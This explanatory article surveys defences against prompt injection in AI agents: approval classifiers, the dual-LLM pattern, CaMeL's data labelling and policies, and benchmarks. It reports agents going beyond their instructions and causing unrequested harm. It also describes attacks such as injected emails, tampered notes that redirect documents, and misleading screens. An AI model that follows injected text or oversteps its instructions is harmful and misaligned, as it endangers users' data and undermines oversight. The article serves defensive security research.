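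### Letting a model review the action

An approval classifier isn't subject to approval fatigue. Anthropic's classifier compares risky tool calls with what the user asked for and is designed to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It is part of auto mode, which became the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps, which would extend automatic review beyond programmers.

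In 2023, Willison considered automatic approval of low-risk actions, and it made him very nervous because attackers look for the unusual cases that a statistical system gets wrong. Test results give this concern some support. In March, Anthropic tried the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17 percent. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

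*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside stress test, used deliberately ambiguous instructions. The classifier missed as many as 81 percent of risky actions, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). More than a third of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Anthropic has since strengthened the system in response to attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after which the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

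There is also some evidence from real use. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained severe harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, though, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

In a blog post, Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the main risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer". If the average reviewer stops 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, that is a weak standard. Anthropic called the switch to automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

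Automatic review also makes it harder for users to see why an action was allowed. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer that gave them little transparency or control.

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well the classifier stops prompt injection, which none of these results measures directly. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

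But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time, or less than once in 720 attempts on average. The classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection it adds. Auto mode also screens incoming content for injections, so the classifier's own contribution would be hard to isolate even if more attacks had succeeded without auto mode.

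In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when it had full access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and 5.83 percent of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. The reviewer therefore seems to have stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tailored them to a particular reviewer might succeed more often.

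## The case for restricting the agent by design: the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, sees an action only after the assistant has requested it. Some researchers would rather build the assistant so that injected text can't produce the request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger a consequential action. Safety would then depend mostly on the software, and much less on whether a tired user reads a confirmation prompt.

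These designs are worth having only if they remove most confirmations and the assistant can still do what people want. This kind of safety is easy to get by making the assistant useless, since an assistant that never reads email can't be misled by it.

### Two models and a controller

Willison's dual-LLM pattern of April 2023 splits the assistant into two large language models (LLMs). The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

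In his example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email and assigns the result to a variable, `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name. The privileged model sees the name but not the text.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the real text and sends it to the quarantined model.
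4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
5. The privileged model asks for `$VAR2` to appear on the user's screen, and the controller displays the text.

If the email contains an instruction to delete other messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the privileged model never reads its output. The instruction therefore produces no deletion request for the user to approve or refuse.

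Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then pass it to the privileged model.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection, and every new feature is another chance to make that mistake.

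The quarantined model can also still write to the user, and injected text might lead it to persuade the user to copy private data and paste it somewhere unsafe. The phishing emails that Barracuda found exploit the same weakness, since a model can give the user a false summary without making a tool call.

### A safe plan with the wrong address

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Willison (2025) says in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him. In the researchers' example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

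The privileged model can plan this from the request alone. The assistant has to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. Nothing in the notes can add a step to this plan, but the quarantined model still extracts the address from them. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there while following the plan correctly.

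Control flow is which actions run and in what order, and data flow is which values those actions use. The dual-LLM pattern protects control flow. To protect data flow as well, the software has to track where each value, such as an address, came from.

### How CaMeL tracks the data

CaMeL, the design that DeepMind proposed in response, does this. Before the assistant reads anything, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Simplified, the program looks like this:

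```
message = latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we are meeting tomorrow")
```

An interpreter then executes the program step by step. DeepMind wrote its own interpreter so that it could also track data. When the first line runs, the interpreter attaches a capability label to `message`, which records the data's source and who may receive it. On the second line, the quarantined model has to return something in the form of an email address. Because `address` derives from `message`, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.

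Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments, then return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In Willison's example, the policies always allow reading the latest email but allow sending one only to a trusted recipient.

Suppose the quarantined model finds the address Bob has always used, and the user's policies list it as trusted. The interpreter then sends the reminder without showing a confirmation prompt.

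If the address is unknown, Bob may have changed jobs, or an attacker may have planted the address. The interpreter can't distinguish the two cases, so it holds the email and prompts the user.

A rule based on the type of operation would have prompted the user both times, because sending email is always a consequential action. CaMeL prompts the user only when the recipient is in doubt. Injected text can't suppress the prompt, because neither model decides whether to show it. Delaying the tool call doesn't help an attacker either, provided the system keeps its labels between turns.

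Labels can also limit who receives private data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the usual rule for combining labels. If users A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both may go only to B and C, who are on both lists. An attempt to send the summary to anyone else fails the check, however the attacker worded the instruction.

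Willison likes that CaMeL doesn't have to recognize an attack. He distrusts filters because attackers look for whatever the filters miss. The security writer Schneier, in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, also thought CaMeL looked like an important advance.

The protection still covers only what the policy checks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. The recipient is fixed in advance, but the text comes from the calendar, and anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text there. A policy that checks only the recipient would let the email go out with whatever the attacker wrote in it. A stricter policy could also require trusted text, but then the user would get a confirmation prompt every time they shared their schedule.

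### How many confirmations disappear

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, counted the confirmations that such designs save. They used AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. Their starting point was an agent that asks before every consequential action. They compared it with the same agent plus labels and policies, with FIDES, an earlier design that hides untrusted text in variables much as CaMeL does, and with their own agent, PRUDENTIA. These are the averages over five runs with GPT-5:

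| Agent | Confirmations in completed tasks | Tasks completed with none | Tasks completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Same agent with labels and policies | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

The first agent needed about three confirmations for every four tasks it completed. PRUDENTIA completed slightly more tasks and needed only about one confirmation for every 11.

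Labels and policies alone removed only about a fifth of the confirmations. Most of PRUDENTIA's gain came from telling the model about the labels and policies, so that it could plan around actions that would need approval. FIDES and PRUDENTIA both let the model open a variable and read the untrusted text, but the interpreter then treats everything the model does afterwards as tainted. Before the model opens a variable, PRUDENTIA makes it explain why it has to read the text and list the tool calls it intends to make next.

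The result depends a lot on the model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cut confirmations from 59.4 to 23.8, but task completion also fell from 72.2 to 61.4 percent. The extra planning also made PRUDENTIA with GPT-4o cost about four to ten times as much per task as the simple agent with labels, though the average never went much above six cents.

Instead of testing real users, the researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and reject every malicious one, which is optimistic given how people have behaved in tests. They also left out confirmations in tasks that the agent failed to complete. In most of those tasks, the agent kept trying actions that the policies blocked, and a real user would have had to respond to at least some of these requests.

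Someone also still needs to check the assistant's work, even when there are fewer security questions. The policies can't detect when a model has misunderstood the user. If the user asks for a reminder to Bob and the model writes the wrong date, the policies allow the email because Bob is a trusted recipient. Kolluri and colleagues say that this kind of design can replace human approval as a defense against attacks, but not in general.

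### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL writes its program before it reads any data, so it works best when the request determines the steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think most requests to an email and calendar assistant are like this. For example, the number of colleagues to notify about a vacation may not be known in advance, but the steps are still to find them and send each one an email.

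These designs suit other jobs badly, including programming. A programming agent learns what to do next from documentation and other people's code, which are untrusted content. In the safest version the paper considers, a quarantined model reduces all of this to a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The agent then loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. In a post with the same title as the paper, Willison (2025) wonders whether a creative attacker could fit something harmful even into 30 characters.

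The paper concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they run on current kinds of language model, and it recommends building agents for particular applications instead. A customer service chatbot that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, and never reads their results, is immune to injections in the data it handles, but it is not what most people mean by an assistant.

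*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. In each task, the agent has to change its plan along the way and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells it to log in first. Each of the four models in the main comparison completed between 10 and 60 percent of the tasks without a defense, but none with CaMeL.

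Li and colleagues designed every task to require the kind of replanning CaMeL rules out, which helps explain the score of zero. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the test doesn't show what CaMeL could do with a person's help. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, so AgentDojo results probably overstate how well designs that plan in advance work. The share of real tasks that require replanning must lie somewhere between the shares in the two benchmarks, but neither benchmark measures it.

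DRIFT regains some usefulness with a looser design. It also starts from a plan, but it can approve changes to the plan during the task. With GPT-4o, it completed 30 percent of the AgentDyn tasks and let 0.8 percent of attacks succeed, while the undefended agent completed 53 percent and let 38 percent succeed.

Even when a task suits CaMeL, its policies can stop the agent from completing it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Part of such a loss may come from how researchers score the tests. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier tests counted a task as failed if a policy blocked one of its steps, while the undefended agents in the comparison could act as if someone had approved everything. If a user could approve the blocked steps, the agent would complete some of the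 failed tasks, but each would require a confirmation prompt.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, because the interpreter updates labels only for steps that run. This supports Willison's early worry that such systems are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on an interpreter whose security properties they proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without its checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

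### Agents that click

Agents like Operator are a harder case because they choose each click based on a screen full of untrusted content. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write the whole plan without access to the screen, with a branch for every situation it might run into, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. A quarantined model then identified which situation applied from the screen.

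These plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the restriction, it completed 28 percent on the first attempt with the restriction, and 57 percent when it had five attempts at each. The approach works, which many people had doubted, but an assistant that fails on the first attempt at most of the tasks it could do before would be hard to sell.

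The attacker can no longer add actions to the plan, but can still influence which branch the agent takes. Misleading content on the screen may cause the quarantined model to report a situation that doesn't exist, sending the agent down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried two kinds of cross-checking, and attacks got past both.

Policies would be the natural remedy, but they depend on actions having a clear meaning, such as sending an email, where a policy can inspect the recipient. They can't do much with a click at a certain point on the screen.

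### Who writes the policies, and how often they ask

Someone has to write and maintain the policies. *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has detailed rules, the guarantee holds only if every rule is correct and complete. Developers must also document the format of each tool's output in advance, because CaMeL's program has to handle that output before any model has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this documentation a modest, one-time job.

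Policies are more of a continuing burden. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 14 policy layers in commercial products and found that 11 were fixed before the agent started work. Fixed policies become outdated as the agent gains new tools. The survey also found that end users' rules tend to be plain-text instructions to the model, which an injection can override, while developers write the rules that software enforces.

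That is a problem in the Bob example, because a developer can't know whom each user trusts. Willison says he is deeply nervous about anything that requires end users to think about security policies, which he still struggles with himself after two decades around application security. Yan's participants mostly set their own rules to "ask", which postpones the decision until a confirmation prompt appears.

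Strict labels can also spread until they block ordinary work, a problem known as label creep. Any result that draws on restricted data inherits the restriction, as does anything made from that result. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of agents that share tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Arranging the agents better helped, but often by only a few percentage points, and no arrangement stopped the spread. Their simulation is stricter than CaMeL in one respect, because an agent that touches sensitive data stays restricted permanently, whereas CaMeL labels individual values. They conclude that these systems need safe ways to relax a label.

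When a policy blocks an action, *APPA* (2026) looks for another route instead of abandoning the task. It reports success rates between 64 and 91 percent, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs.

Another way is to ask the user, but this brings back the problem of approval fatigue. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests human authorization for decisions to trust outside data or release private data. PRUDENTIA uses human authorization for trusting data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. However, a careless "yes" then covers everything in the email, including any text the user didn't notice. The software could show where the data came from to help the user decide, but Kolluri and colleagues left the design of that screen to future work.

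PRUDENTIA deliberately omits a similar blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether sharing is appropriate usually depends on who receives the data and why. The user must confirm each release separately, so someone who often shares private files with new people would still see many confirmation prompts.
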